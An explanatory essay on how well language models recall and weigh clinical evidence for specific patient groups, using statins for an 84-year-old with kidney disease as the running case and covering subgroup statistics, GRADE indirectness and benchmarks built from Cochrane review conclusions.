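# Can language models be trusted to recall and weigh medical evidence for a particular group of patients?

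## Clinical evidence and what a language model remembers of it

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. Doctors and patients now ask them medical questions, and a model can answer many of these from memory. Whether the answer deserves trust depends on what the model has retained from medical research and on the patient. Most studies report an average over all participants, but the person asking usually has a particular patient in mind.

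One could ask a model whether statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent a first heart attack or stroke in adults, and then ask the same about an 84-year-old patient with chronic kidney disease.

For adults in general, a good answer should give the size of the benefit and the level of risk at which it justifies a daily pill. Both are easy to find in *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022), by the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of experts on preventive care. Across 15 trials with 74,390 participants, people on a statin had a 28% lower risk of cardiovascular events, or about 1.3 fewer people in every hundred having one. The task force recommends a statin for people aged 40 to 75 who have at least one risk factor, such as smoking or high blood pressure, and at least a 10% chance of a cardiovascular event within ten years.

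The older patient is a much harder case. The task force made no recommendation for or against statins for people aged 76 and over because it judged the evidence insufficient. That was fair in 2022 but is now out of date. In August 2026, investigators reported that atorvastatin, a common statin, cut cardiovascular events by 30% over a median of 5.9 years in STAREE, an Australian trial of 9,971 people aged 70 or more. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) points out that deaths from cardiovascular causes did not differ significantly. The Medical Republic's *Statins deliver for the over-70s* reports that the benefit looked similar in participants aged 75 and over.

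It is still unclear whether STAREE's results apply to this patient. Its participants were 74.7 years old on average, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2026). The protocol, set out in *Statins for extension of disability-free survival and primary prevention of cardiovascular events* (Zoungas, Curtis and colleagues, 2023), excluded anyone with moderate or severe kidney disease. The registry entry, copied in Veeva's *A Clinical Trial of Statin Therapy for Reducing Events in the Elderly*, sets the limit at an eGFR (a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter) below 45 or persistent protein in the urine. A good answer therefore starts by asking how bad the kidney disease is. A patient with an eGFR of 52 and no protein in the urine might have qualified for STAREE, but one with an eGFR of 35 would not have.

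At 35, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, a commentary on the latest American guideline, cites a trial called SHARP, in which a statin plus a second drug reduced major events from clogged arteries in people with moderate to severe kidney disease. It also cites two trials in dialysis patients in which statins made no significant difference. For the very old, the evidence comes from studies of health records. In *Effectiveness and safety of using statin therapy for the primary prevention*, Xu, Yau and colleagues (2025) compared people in Hong Kong with kidney disease who did and did not start a statin. Among those aged 85 and over, the starters had a 12% lower risk of cardiovascular disease and an 11% lower risk of death. *Statins, Mortality, and Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events Among US Veterans* reports fewer deaths among those who started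 a statin but no fewer cardiovascular events. This is odd, because statins are supposed to work by preventing such events. Perhaps doctors gave statins to patients who were more likely to survive anyway.

The American guideline also becomes less firm after 75. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) describes treatment as "recommended" for people aged 40 to 75 with stage 3 or 4 kidney disease, and as something that "can be considered" after 75. Anderson, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Geriatric Clinicians*, makes starting a statin at 75 or over conditional on a life expectancy of at least two and a half years. A good answer for the 84-year-old would therefore be that a statin may well help, that trials have included few similar patients, and that the choice depends on frailty, other medicines and what the patient wants.

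### From a trial to a guideline

In a randomised trial, investigators use chance to assign people to the treatment or the comparison. STAREE's participants were equally likely to receive atorvastatin or an identical placebo, and neither they nor the trial staff knew which. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so if the outcomes differ by more than luck would explain, the drug is the likely cause. In Xu and colleagues' study, doctors in Hong Kong had already chosen who got a statin, so the researchers could adjust only for differences that were in the records.

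A single trial may be small, or its result may be skewed by chance. A systematic review gathers and appraises all the research on one question by a method fixed in advance, so that the reviewers cannot pick the studies they like. Cochrane, a charity, is the largest producer of these reviews. According to *Chapter I* of its handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), a full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, so the newest trial may well be missing from it.

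Many reviews contain a meta-analysis, the statistical combination of several studies' results into one estimate, the pooled effect. In its simplest form this is a weighted average:

pooled effect = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here y is the effect in one trial (or its logarithm, if the effect is a relative risk) and w is one divided by the square of that trial's standard error, so more precise trials count for more. Suppose a small trial finds a relative risk of 0.70, and a larger one, with half the standard error, finds 0.90. The larger trial gets four times the weight, and the pooled relative risk is 0.86. Nobody can work back from 0.86 to the two original results or to the kinds of patient in each trial.

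A guideline panel turns such reviews into advice, and has to weigh harms and patients' wishes as well as benefits. The standard system for expressing how sure a panel is, GRADE, rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and observational evidence, like the Hong Kong study, starts at low. Raters then lower the rating for faults such as bias, imprecision or unexplained disagreement between studies.

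They can also mark it down for indirectness, which Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, define as a mismatch between the question and the best evidence available, whether in the patients, the treatments or the outcomes. In one of their examples, a panel writing a guideline on pancreatitis in children found very little on antibiotics in that age group, so it looked for studies of adults, based its recommendation on those and described the evidence as limited. But Guyatt and colleagues would usually leave the rating unchanged when the patients in a trial are only somewhat older or younger than the patient in question, because a treatment's proportional effect seldom differs between such groups. This is a reason to answer the 84-year-old's question from the general evidence. The next section uses statistics to examine how far that reasoning holds.

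### Who is missing from the trials

Indirectness comes up so often because trials leave out many of the people doctors treat. *Inclusion of older adults in UK clinical research* covers 455,734 people who joined British studies between 2022 and 2024, of whom 3.2% were over 85. Some trials set an upper age limit. *Precision Medicine*, a review that covers ageing and drug research, notes that others exclude people with additional diseases or cognitive impairment. These rules disproportionately exclude older people.

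They also exclude people of any age who have several diseases. *A Digital Tool for Clinical Evidence–Driven Guideline Development* cites a review of 305 trials, half of which excluded more than three quarters of the people with the condition under study. Children need a parent's consent and often a different dose, so investigators tend to test adults first.

Trials in some fields almost routinely exclude pregnant women. *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Clinical Trials in Critical Care Medicine* reports that 46 of 62 trials on conditions other than COVID-19 excluded them, and the reviewers considered the exclusion poorly justified in 14 of the 46. *The inclusion of pregnant women in research during disease outbreaks globally* reports that investigators cite concern for the fetus and a lack of safety data in pregnancy. The second reason is circular, since the exclusions are part of why the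 data are lacking.

### How a model comes to hold medical facts

A language model receives all of this as text. During training, software feeds the model a passage, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what the model produces. After enough repetitions, they encode a good deal of medical knowledge, although nobody entered any of it by hand. The knowledge a model can state from its weights alone is called implicit or parametric knowledge.

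A language model's weights hold no record of which study a statement came from. Each training passage shifts many weights slightly, and each weight contributes to many facts. When a model names a trial, it generates the name as a likely continuation of the text, like the rest of the sentence, so the reference may be right, wrong or a blend of two real papers. In *MedREQAL*, Vladika, Schneider and Matthes (2024) asked six models questions from Cochrane reviews, and the models often mentioned reviews or meta-analyses unprompted. Some of the studies they cited were old. In one case, a model recalled a 2016 review that had found too little evidence for a verdict, although its 2023 update had reached a positive one.

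The statin question has the same problem. A model whose training text ended in the spring of 2026 would have missed the STAREE trial, so its answer about people over 75 would be wrong today even if it had perfect recall.

A model presumably also remembers a fact better when its training text repeats it often. The fact that statins prevent heart attacks appears thousands of times in textbooks, guidelines, leaflets and newspapers, while only a handful of documents mention that STAREE excluded people with an eGFR below 45. One would expect a model to remember the first fact much better than the second. Results for unusual patients are often as obscure as the second, reported in a single row of a table.

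### Recalling a study, recalling a synthesis, carrying one out

People who say that a model "knows the evidence" may mean any of three abilities. The first is recalling a single study, for example that STAREE gave 40 mg of atorvastatin to people aged 70 and over, and whom it left out. The second is recalling a published synthesis, such as the task force's 28% figure. The third is carrying out a synthesis, which means collecting the studies, judging which to trust and which included people like the patient, combining them and deciding how certain the result is.

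A correct answer about a pooled finding doesn't show whether the model can recall and pool the trials itself or only remembers someone else's synthesis. A model that correctly puts the benefit of statins at a bit over a quarter may have been trained on hundreds of documents that give that figure. It may not remember any of the 15 trials behind the figure or be able to pool even two results.

For the average adult, it is enough for the model to recall a published synthesis. This is probably better than having it synthesize the evidence itself, given how long experts spend on a review. But there may be no published synthesis for an 84-year-old with an eGFR of 35, so the model would have to recall the separate studies, including their exclusions, and combine them itself. If it lacks those details, it can still produce a fluent answer by adding the patient's age to the general one. A reader who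 does not know the trials would have trouble telling this from an answer based on the relevant studies.

### Closed-book and open-book tests

In a closed-book test, the model gets only the question and must answer from what it learned in training, while an open-book test also supplies relevant studies or abstracts. Vladika and colleagues chose the closed-book form because supplying the abstract would have tested reading comprehension rather than recall.

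Using closed-book and open-book tests together helps locate a fault. If a model fails closed-book but passes open-book, it lacked the facts but could use them when they were supplied. If a model fails even with the right abstracts in its input, the problem is in how it reads or weighs evidence. The tests don't separate these faults perfectly, because a model may answer an open-book question from memory, whatever the abstracts contain.

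Much of the early work was closed-book and used exam questions. The best-known example is *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, a 2023 paper by Singhal and colleagues at Google, in which a model correctly answered about two thirds of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Models have since largely solved such tests. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong and colleagues, 2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks, cites a score of 96% on the same kind of question for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. Scores on tests that imitate clinical practice were much lower at the time. Exam questions also tend to have one settled answer, unlike the question about the 84-year-old.

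Many medical tools now search the literature before they answer, a step known as retrieval. The model's memory still matters in many of these tools because the model writes the search. If its memory includes the fact that statin trials often exclude people with kidney problems, it can search for that. If not, it may search for "statins in older adults" and get the general papers.

The model then has to read the search results. The abstract of the STAREE protocol lists cardiovascular disease, diabetes and dementia as reasons for exclusion, but kidney disease appears only in the full text. A model given only the abstract needs some background knowledge even to infer that the trial might not cover this patient. Sometimes the search finds nothing useful, presumably most often for the groups that trials leave out. The model must then answer from memory or abstain, which means telling the user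 that it cannot answer or that the evidence does not settle the question.

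## When an average result holds for one group of patients

Anyone grading a model's answer about people over 75 has to first work out what the trials show about them. This is hard because a trial may include a few hundred older people among thousands of younger ones, and their results may differ from everyone else's by chance alone.

A real difference of this kind is called effect modification. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) define it in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* as a treatment effect that varies with the level of another variable, such as age. A trait can make an outcome more likely without modifying the treatment's effect. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) give the example of smoking in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook. Smoking strongly predicts death over the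 next ten years but may not affect how well a drug prevents it. Similarly, people over 75 have more strokes than younger people, but that doesn't mean a drug prevents a smaller share of their strokes.

### A worked example

Suppose investigators test a drug against heart attacks and strokes in 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are over 75. Half of each age group gets the drug. Among the under-75s, 450 of the 4,500 people in the control group have a heart attack or stroke, compared with 360 of the 4,500 on the drug. The risk is 10% without the drug and 8% with it, a risk ratio (or relative risk) of 0.80. Among the over-75s, 100 of the 500 people in the control group have a heart attack or stroke, compared with 105 of the 500 on the drug, a risk ratio of 1.05. At face value, the drug prevents a fifth of heart attacks and strokes in younger people and none in older people.

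How far to trust these ratios depends on their standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would vary by chance if the investigators repeated the trial. Statisticians work with the natural logarithm of the risk ratio, because chance errors are roughly symmetrical on that scale. If a of n₁ treated patients and c of n₂ control patients have an event, then:

SE of the log risk ratio = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂)

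The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the log risk ratio, with both ends then converted back to risk ratios. It is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

Pooling the two groups uses the weighted average from the previous section, with age groups in place of trials. Here y is each group's log risk ratio and its weight is 1/SE². The pooled value has a standard error of its own:

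SE of the pooled value = 1 / √(1/SE₁² + 1/SE₂²)

| | Events on control | Events on drug | Log risk ratio | SE | Weight (1/SE²) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 450 of 4,500 | 360 of 4,500 | −0.223 | 0.067 | 219.5 | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.91) |
| Over 75 | 100 of 500 | 105 of 500 | 0.049 | 0.125 | 64.4 | 1.05 (0.82 to 1.34) |
| Pooled | | | −0.161 | 0.059 | 283.9 | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96) |

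The pooled result is a clear benefit, but the under-75s supply 77% of the weight, so it mostly describes them.

To find out whether the two groups really differ, one has to compare their effects directly. The interaction test does this by dividing the gap between the log risk ratios by the standard error of that gap:

z = (y₂ − y₁) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = 0.272 / 0.142 ≈ 1.92

This gives a p-value of about 0.055, meaning that if the drug had the same relative effect at all ages, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in about 5.5% of such trials.

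Comparing groups by whether the result is statistically significant in each is common but, according to Deeks and colleagues, extremely misleading, because the smaller group may contain too little information to detect an effect. If the invented drug worked exactly as well in the over-75s as in younger people, 1,000 older participants would yield a significant result only about 37% of the time.

Saying that the drug does or doesn't work in people over 75 would overstate the evidence. The interval for that group runs from an 18% lower risk to a 34% higher one, which includes both no effect and the pooled value of 0.85. A good answer would be that the drug works on average, that the older participants showed no benefit, and that there were too few of them to tell whether they really differ. With 2,000 over-75s in each arm and the same event rates, the p-value would be about 0.003 and the case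 for a real difference would be much stronger.

### The case for the overall result

Many trialists would still advise the over-75s to rely on the pooled result of 0.85. Their favourite example is ISIS-2, which tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988) reports that over five weeks, 804 people on aspirin died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 on placebo.

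*The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, from Testing Treatments, reports that the editors of the Lancet wanted a table of subgroup results from an aspirin trial. The investigators agreed on condition that its first line compared patients by star sign. *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table from EBCTCG, a group that pools breast cancer trials, gives the numbers. Among people born under Gemini or Libra, 150 died on aspirin and 147 on placebo. Among those born under the other ten signs, 654 died on aspirin and 869 on placebo, a large benefit.

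This contrast would pass an interaction test, even though nobody believes that aspirin doesn't work for people born under Gemini. The investigators reported that, with aspirin, the odds of death were 9% higher for the two signs and 28% lower for the rest. A rough calculation from those figures gives a p-value of about 0.003, far lower than the 0.055 in the worked example. But the test assumes that the groups were chosen before anyone saw the results. There are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, so anyone who searches through them has a good chance of finding a pair with a striking result.

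More sensible subgroups carry the same risk. If investigators run ten independent interaction tests on a treatment that works equally well in everyone, they have a 40% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. EBCTCG also describe an invented trial in which mortality falls by almost half in women born on odd dates and hardly at all in those born on even dates. Chance alone would produce a contrast at least that large about one in eight times.

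Mistakes of this kind have affected patients. The first large trial of aspirin after a transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode, appeared to show a benefit in men but not in women. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) recount in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* that many doctors then withheld aspirin from women with cerebrovascular disease for years. Later studies and meta-analyses did not reproduce the difference.

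This position is weakest in assuming that real differences in relative effect are uncommon. Attempts to replicate subgroup findings usually fail, but Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that such attempts are rare. Most trials also have too few patients in any one subgroup to detect a moderate difference. Relative effects may therefore appear more uniform across subgroups than they are.

### The case against the average

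*The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) argues against treating everyone who would qualify for a trial as equally likely to benefit. Participants in the same trial can differ severalfold in their baseline risk, the risk they would face without the treatment, so their absolute benefit can differ even when the relative effect is the same for everyone.

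Suppose a drug has a risk ratio of 0.80 in every patient and causes a serious bleed in 10 of every 1,000 people who take it.

| Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Events prevented per 1,000 | People treated to prevent one event | Events prevented minus bleeds caused, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 4 | 250 | −6 |
| 10% | 8% | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| 20% | 16% | 40 | 25 | 30 |
| 50% | 40% | 100 | 10 | 90 |

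If a bleed is as bad as the event the drug might prevent, people in the top row are better off without the drug. Telling them "It cuts your risk by a fifth" would be accurate but bad advice. Effect modification depends on the scale used: the risk ratio is the same in every row, but the absolute benefit varies 25-fold. Kent and colleagues consider the absolute difference the one that matters for decisions.

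A real example is RITA-3, a trial of invasive against non-invasive treatment for acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and unstable angina. The event rate was about eight times as high in the highest-risk eighth of participants as in the lowest-risk quarter. The benefits of invasive treatment outweighed the harms in high-risk patients, but low-risk patients did not benefit. Comparing men with women, or old with young, could easily miss this pattern because a patient's risk depends on many traits at once.

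Kent and colleagues therefore recommend risk modelling. Analysts predict each participant's risk from several traits, preferably with a formula developed on other patients, and then compare treatment with control at each level of predicted risk. Kent and colleagues are much warier of searching the data for traits that change the relative effect, because they expect this to produce many false findings. They think highly credible differences in relative effect will be rare in trials of ordinary size.

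The two positions therefore overlap. Someone persuaded by the star signs would take the relative effect from the whole trial. A follower of PATH would often start from the same figure, but would then apply it to the patient's own baseline risk. In the worked example, the over-75s have twice the baseline risk of younger people. If the pooled ratio of 0.85 holds for both groups, the drug prevents 30 events per 1,000 older people and 15 per 1,000 younger ones. Withholding it from older people because their own result was not significant could deny it to those with the most to gain. But bleeding and other harms also often become more common with age, so a good answer must include them.

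People still disagree about how much to trust 0.85 for the over-75s. One compromise, called shrinkage, is to pull their own result towards the result in younger people. Suppose a statistician thinks, before seeing the data, that age rarely changes this drug's risk ratio by more than about a fifth (formally, that the difference in log risk ratios has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1). Combining that belief with the trial gives a risk ratio of 0.91 for the over-75s, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.08. This is probably the most reasonable single estimate, but it depends on the starting guess. Someone who expected age to matter more would get an estimate closer to 1.05.

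### When to believe a subgroup claim

ICEMAN is a checklist for judging whether an apparent difference between subgroups is real. Schandelmaier and colleagues drew up a list of 36 criteria from earlier publications, reduced it with a panel of experts, and tried out drafts on 17 likely users. For a single trial there are five questions, each with four possible answers:

- Did the investigators predict the difference, including its direction? In a trial of vasopressin for septic shock, they expected more benefit in severe cases and saw signs of more benefit in milder ones, which counts against the claim.
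- Does earlier evidence, ideally from another trial, support the difference?
- Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? A p-value above 0.05 gets the worst answer and one of 0.005 or less gets the best.
- Did the investigators test few traits, or correct for the number they tested? Three or fewer is good. More than ten without a correction gets the worst answer.
- If the trait is a number, such as age, did they avoid an arbitrary cut-off? The worst practice is to try several and keep the one with the biggest difference.

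The first of the eight questions in the version for meta-analyses is whether the comparison was made within trials or between them. If a drug does better in a trial of 60-year-olds than in a separate trial of 80-year-olds, the reason may be a difference in dose or length of follow-up rather than age. The same caution applies to closely matching results from different trials, such as STAREE's result and the task force's figure for adults in general.

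The worst answers largely determine the overall rating. One such answer usually limits a claim's credibility to moderate at most, and two usually limit it to low at most. Schandelmaier and colleagues advise using a separate estimate for each subgroup if the rating is moderate or high, and the overall result for everyone if it is low or very low.

In the worked example, the p-value of 0.055 gets the worst answer. The claim could still reach moderate credibility if the protocol had correctly predicted less benefit after 75, an earlier trial had found the same, and age was one of only two traits tested. The estimate for the over-75s would then be 1.05 (0.82 to 1.34), with a note about the uncertainty. If age was instead one of fifteen traits, with no correction, the rating would be low at best and the estimate would be 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96). The patients and events are the same in both cases,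 so a model that recalls the results but nothing about the protocol has no way to determine which estimate to use.

Schandelmaier and colleagues say that ICEMAN's thresholds are arbitrary and that the experts disagreed about them, especially those for p-values. Too few subgroup findings have been tested in a second trial to check yet whether highly rated claims hold up more often. The manual's label for any p-value above 0.05, "chance a very likely explanation", also seems too strong for 0.055. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that chance is the only explanation, so it cannot show how likely that explanation is.

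ICEMAN also applies only to claims that a difference exists, so a low rating for the worked example would not show that the drug works equally well at all ages.

### When the trials left the group out

An interaction test needs patients from both groups. If the trials included both older and younger people, GRADE treats a difference between their results as possible inconsistency. According to *Core GRADE 3* (2025), reviewers should summarize the evidence and rate its certainty separately for each subgroup if the difference is credible, and otherwise assess all the studies together.

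If nearly all the evidence comes from younger people, reviewers can't compare results between age groups, and the problem becomes indirectness. Guyatt and colleagues say that reviewers must then reason from biology and from similar conditions, which they consider less secure. They would usually not lower the certainty rating for a difference in age alone (see the previous section).

In one case, carrying trial results over to new patients would have been a serious mistake. In trials from 2020 and 2021, two antibody treatments reduced deaths from COVID-19. The omicron variant then arrived with a changed spike protein, the part of the virus the antibodies attach to, and laboratory tests showed that they neutralised it much less well. A World Health Organization panel judged that the old trials were now only very indirect evidence and that strong recommendations against both treatments were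 warranted. The panel had no trials in patients with the new variants, but the laboratory results gave it a specific reason to expect the treatments to fail.

Indirect evidence can also be better than direct evidence. Mechanical heart valves require long-term anticoagulants, which cause bleeding, and reviewers assessed this risk in people on dialysis. Studies of dialysis patients provided only very low-certainty evidence. The reviewers therefore used five trials of the anticoagulant warfarin in other people, where bleeding was about three times as common as on placebo (rate ratio 2.99, interval 1.46 to 6.13). Even after lowering their certainty because this evidence was indirect, they had moderate certainty that mechanical valves would increase bleeding.

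Guyatt and colleagues add that guideline panels sometimes say there is no evidence for a treatment in children when they mean there are no trials in children. A model's answer that "there is no evidence for this group" may contain the same mistake. It would be more useful to report the adult result and say whether there is a particular reason to doubt that it applies to children, such as the way they break down the drug.

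### Two errors a model can make

A model can apply an average result to patients for whom it doesn't hold. On average, tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, reduces deaths from bleeding after an injury. In the CRASH-2 trial, however, the effect depended heavily on how soon treatment began. The risk ratio for death from bleeding was 0.68 within an hour of injury, 0.79 between one and three hours, and 1.44 after three hours (interaction p < 0.0001). Schandelmaier and colleagues rate this difference as moderately credible. A model could do harm if it recommended the drug for someone injured five hours ago because it saves lives on average.

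A model can also assert a difference that chance produced, as doctors did with aspirin in women. Its training text probably encourages this. In the surveys that Schandelmaier and colleagues cite, between 14% and 26% of trials and meta-analyses emphasised at least one possible subgroup difference in the abstract or discussion. Most such claims are never tested again, so the training text will contain many of them and few refutations. A model can also easily produce plausible reasons for a difference. If asked why a drug might fail in patients over 75, it can mention kidney function, frailty or other medicines, whether or not the drug does fail. Because plausible explanations are easy to produce after the fact, ICEMAN gives more credit to one that the investigators wrote down before they saw the results.

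Correcting one of these errors can make the other worse. If a developer trains a model to pay more attention to age, it may apply the average carelessly less often but invent differences between age groups more often. A fair test therefore needs some questions on which the right answer changes with the patient and others on which it stays the same. This applies both to questions about a single trial's subgroups, such as those in the cancer trial PORTEC-3, and to experiments that change only the patient's age in a written case. For the invented drug, an examiner should mark down both a confident yes and a confident no for the over-75s, and give credit to a model that reports the overall benefit and adds that only 1,000 of the 10,000 participants were that old.

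## Tests of memory for the conclusions of systematic reviews

Researchers need thousands of questions with agreed answers to test a model's medical memory, and Cochrane reviews are a convenient source. Each abstract states an objective, which is easy to turn into a question, and ends with the authors' conclusions, which a person or a program can reduce to one of three answers. The model must choose from memory between yes, no and not enough evidence, which some tests call "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information".

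MedREQAL, by Vladika and colleagues (2024), was an early test of this kind, with 2,786 questions from reviews published between 2018 and 2023. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, wrote both the questions and the verdicts. Mixtral, the best of the six models tested, chose the right verdict 62% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 41% of the time. The verdict was "not enough information" for 74% of the questions, so a model that always gave that answer would have beaten both. GPT-4 chose "supported" for 1,835 questions, but only 543 had that verdict.

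Two larger tests appeared in 2025. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes compiled MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions from Cochrane reviews published since 2000. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen used 8,533 reviews published since 2010. OpenAI models again generated the verdicts, GPT-4o-mini for MedRevQA and GPT-4o for Wang and Chen's test.

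### Scores compared with guessing

On Wang and Chen's questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 60.3% of the time and GPT-5 67.8%. But "yes" was the right answer to 5,167 of the 8,530 scored questions, or 60.6%, so GPT-4o-mini did no better than a program that always answers "yes", and GPT-5 did only seven percentage points better.

GPT-4o-mini did remember some of the reviews' conclusions. It correctly answered 40% of the questions whose answer was "no", while a program that always says yes would have missed all of them. A fairer measure is accuracy calculated separately for each verdict, then averaged over the three. Always saying yes scores 33% on this measure, GPT-4o-mini 45% and GPT-5 59%, which suggests that GPT-5 remembered considerably more than GPT-4o-mini.

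Vladika and colleagues used a similar measure for MedRevQA, called macro F1. For each verdict, precision is how often the model is right when it gives that verdict, and recall is how many of the questions with that verdict it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages a model's scores over the three verdicts, so a model can't score well by repeating the most common one. The eight models scored between 36.5 and 45.7 out of 100, with Mistral 24B at the top and GPT-4o at 42.9. Picking verdicts at random would score about 32. PMC-LLaMA scored lowest, although its developers had given it extra training on biomedical papers, including the Cochrane abstracts themselves. It is a small model built on an older one, but its score shows that a model can be trained on the right documents and still fail to recall their conclusions.

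Wang and Chen also broke their results down by field. GPT-5 scored lowest on health and safety at work, at 52.1%, but that field had only 48 reviews, so the true figure could easily be 14 points higher or lower. On 400 reviews about the care of newborn babies, GPT-5 scored 68.8%, about the same as its overall average, while GPT-4o-mini scored 50.5%. A good model therefore isn't necessarily weak on a particular group of patients when whole reviews are devoted to that group.

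### How far to trust the verdicts

The three tests disagree about how often Cochrane reviewers reach a conclusion at all.

| Test | Model that wrote the verdicts | Yes | No | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedREQAL | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 7% | 74% |
| MedRevQA | GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| Wang and Chen | GPT-4o | 61% | 27% | 12% |

The labelling models must have treated the same kind of conclusion differently, because the difference in years covered can't explain the gap. MedREQAL has 2,057 reviews from 2018 to 2023 with the verdict "not enough information". Wang and Chen's set covers those six years and ten more, yet only 1,054 of its reviews have the equivalent verdict. This is partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes marked a negative finding as "not enough information" when the evidence behind it was weak. Vladika and colleagues name this as the most common labelling error in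 MedREQAL.

Hand checks suggest the labels are more accurate than this. Vladika and colleagues judged 92 of 100 labels correct in both of their tests, and Wang and Chen found 86 of 100 fully consistent with the abstract and another 6 partly consistent. These checks may overstate accuracy, because a checker who sees a plausible label next to a hedged conclusion will probably accept it, and for many reviews more than one label is plausible.

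One MedRevQA question is whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2011 review concluded that large, well-run trials were needed, and its verdict was "not enough information". The 2019 update concluded that antibiotics may reduce the risk in children who have already had at least one infection, but that the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against the growth of resistant bacteria. Its verdict was "supported", which omits all the caveats, including which children the finding covers. A model that recalled the 2019 review accurately might reasonably choose "not enough information", and the test would mark it wrong.

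None of the three labels would fit the best answer about the over-75s in the invented heart drug trial either. These tests can measure whether a model remembers the direction of a pooled result, but a correct label is weak evidence that the model knows which patients the result applies to.

### When the right answer is "not enough evidence"

In Wang and Chen's test, GPT-5 scored lowest on the verdict "no evidence", with an F1 of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for "no" and 0.80 for "yes". This matters for patients whom trials leave out, because "no evidence" will more often be the right answer for them.

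Wang and Chen conclude that the model tends to give confident, plausible answers and admits uncertainty too seldom. Their figures suggest that GPT-5 expressed doubt often enough, but mostly about the wrong questions. It correctly identified 37% of the 1,054 questions labelled "no evidence", and 30% of its "no evidence" answers were right. It must therefore have given that answer about 1,300 times, which is more than the number of questions with that label.

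Some of the errors probably come from the labels. GPT-4o rarely used the label "no evidence", so GPT-5 may have been right not to give a definite answer for some reviews labelled yes or no. Even so, when a model answers from memory that "there is no good evidence on this", a doctor should check before believing it.

The models were also poor at recalling how good the evidence was. Wang and Chen asked them to rate it as high, moderate, low, very low or missing. GPT-5 matched the label 38.8% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 32.1%. A model that recalls a finding but not its certainty is likely to present weak and strong results with the same confidence.

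### Well-known reviews and repetition

Accuracy was higher for reviews with more citations. GPT-5 scored 59.1% on reviews with fewer than 10 citations and 79.1% on those with more than 100. GPT-4o-mini rose from about 50% to nearly 80%, so the smaller model almost matched GPT-5 on the most-cited reviews.

Wang and Chen summarise the trend with a logistic regression. It works with the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and it multiplies those odds by a fixed amount for every unit of log(1 + citations). For GPT-5 the amount was 1.34. Wang and Chen describe the effect as a rise of roughly 30% in the odds for each doubling of citations, but whether that is correct depends on which logarithm they used, and the paper leaves this open. With logarithms to base 2, a doubling is one unit and the odds rise by 34%. With natural logarithms,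 a doubling is only 0.69 of a unit, and the rise is smaller:

1.34^0.69 ≈ 1.22, or 22%

Each doubling of citations probably raises the odds of a right answer by 22% rather than 34%. An increase of 22% would turn a 60% chance of a right answer into about 65%. Going from the low group's score of 59.1% to the high group's 79.1% multiplies the odds by about 2.6. If each doubling multiplied them by 1.34, a tenfold increase in citations would produce that change. But reviews in the low group have fewer than 10 citations and those in the high group have more than 100, so typical reviews in the two groups must differ by more than tenfold. If they have 5 and 150 citations, for example, using the natural logarithm predicts that the odds increase 2.6 times, which matches the scores.

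The obvious explanation for the higher accuracy on much-cited reviews is that they probably appear more often in the training text. Wang and Chen checked whether age could explain the result, since older reviews have had more time to collect citations, but accuracy did not rise steadily with age. They did not rule out that much-cited reviews are easier to answer correctly. A review that finds a clear benefit probably attracts more citations than one that finds too little evidence, and GPT-5 is right most often when the verdict is "yes". Comparing accuracy by citations among the "yes" reviews alone would help to settle this.

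Counting what is in the training text would be more direct, but most developers keep that text secret. OLMo 2, one of the models in the MedRevQA test, was trained on a public text collection called Dolma, which contains around 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma for exact phrases and found the name of Cochrane's journal 144,493 times. They also searched for the title of every review in MedRevQA and found that the average number of mentions falls almost steadily from the earliest reviews to the latest.

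Averaged over five models, scores on MedRevQA were lower for reviews from each year after 2016 than for those from any year before. The models' training text ended in about 2023, which can explain a drop in the last year or two but not one that begins in 2017. Newer reviews have had less time to spread across the web, so models may have seen their conclusions less often.

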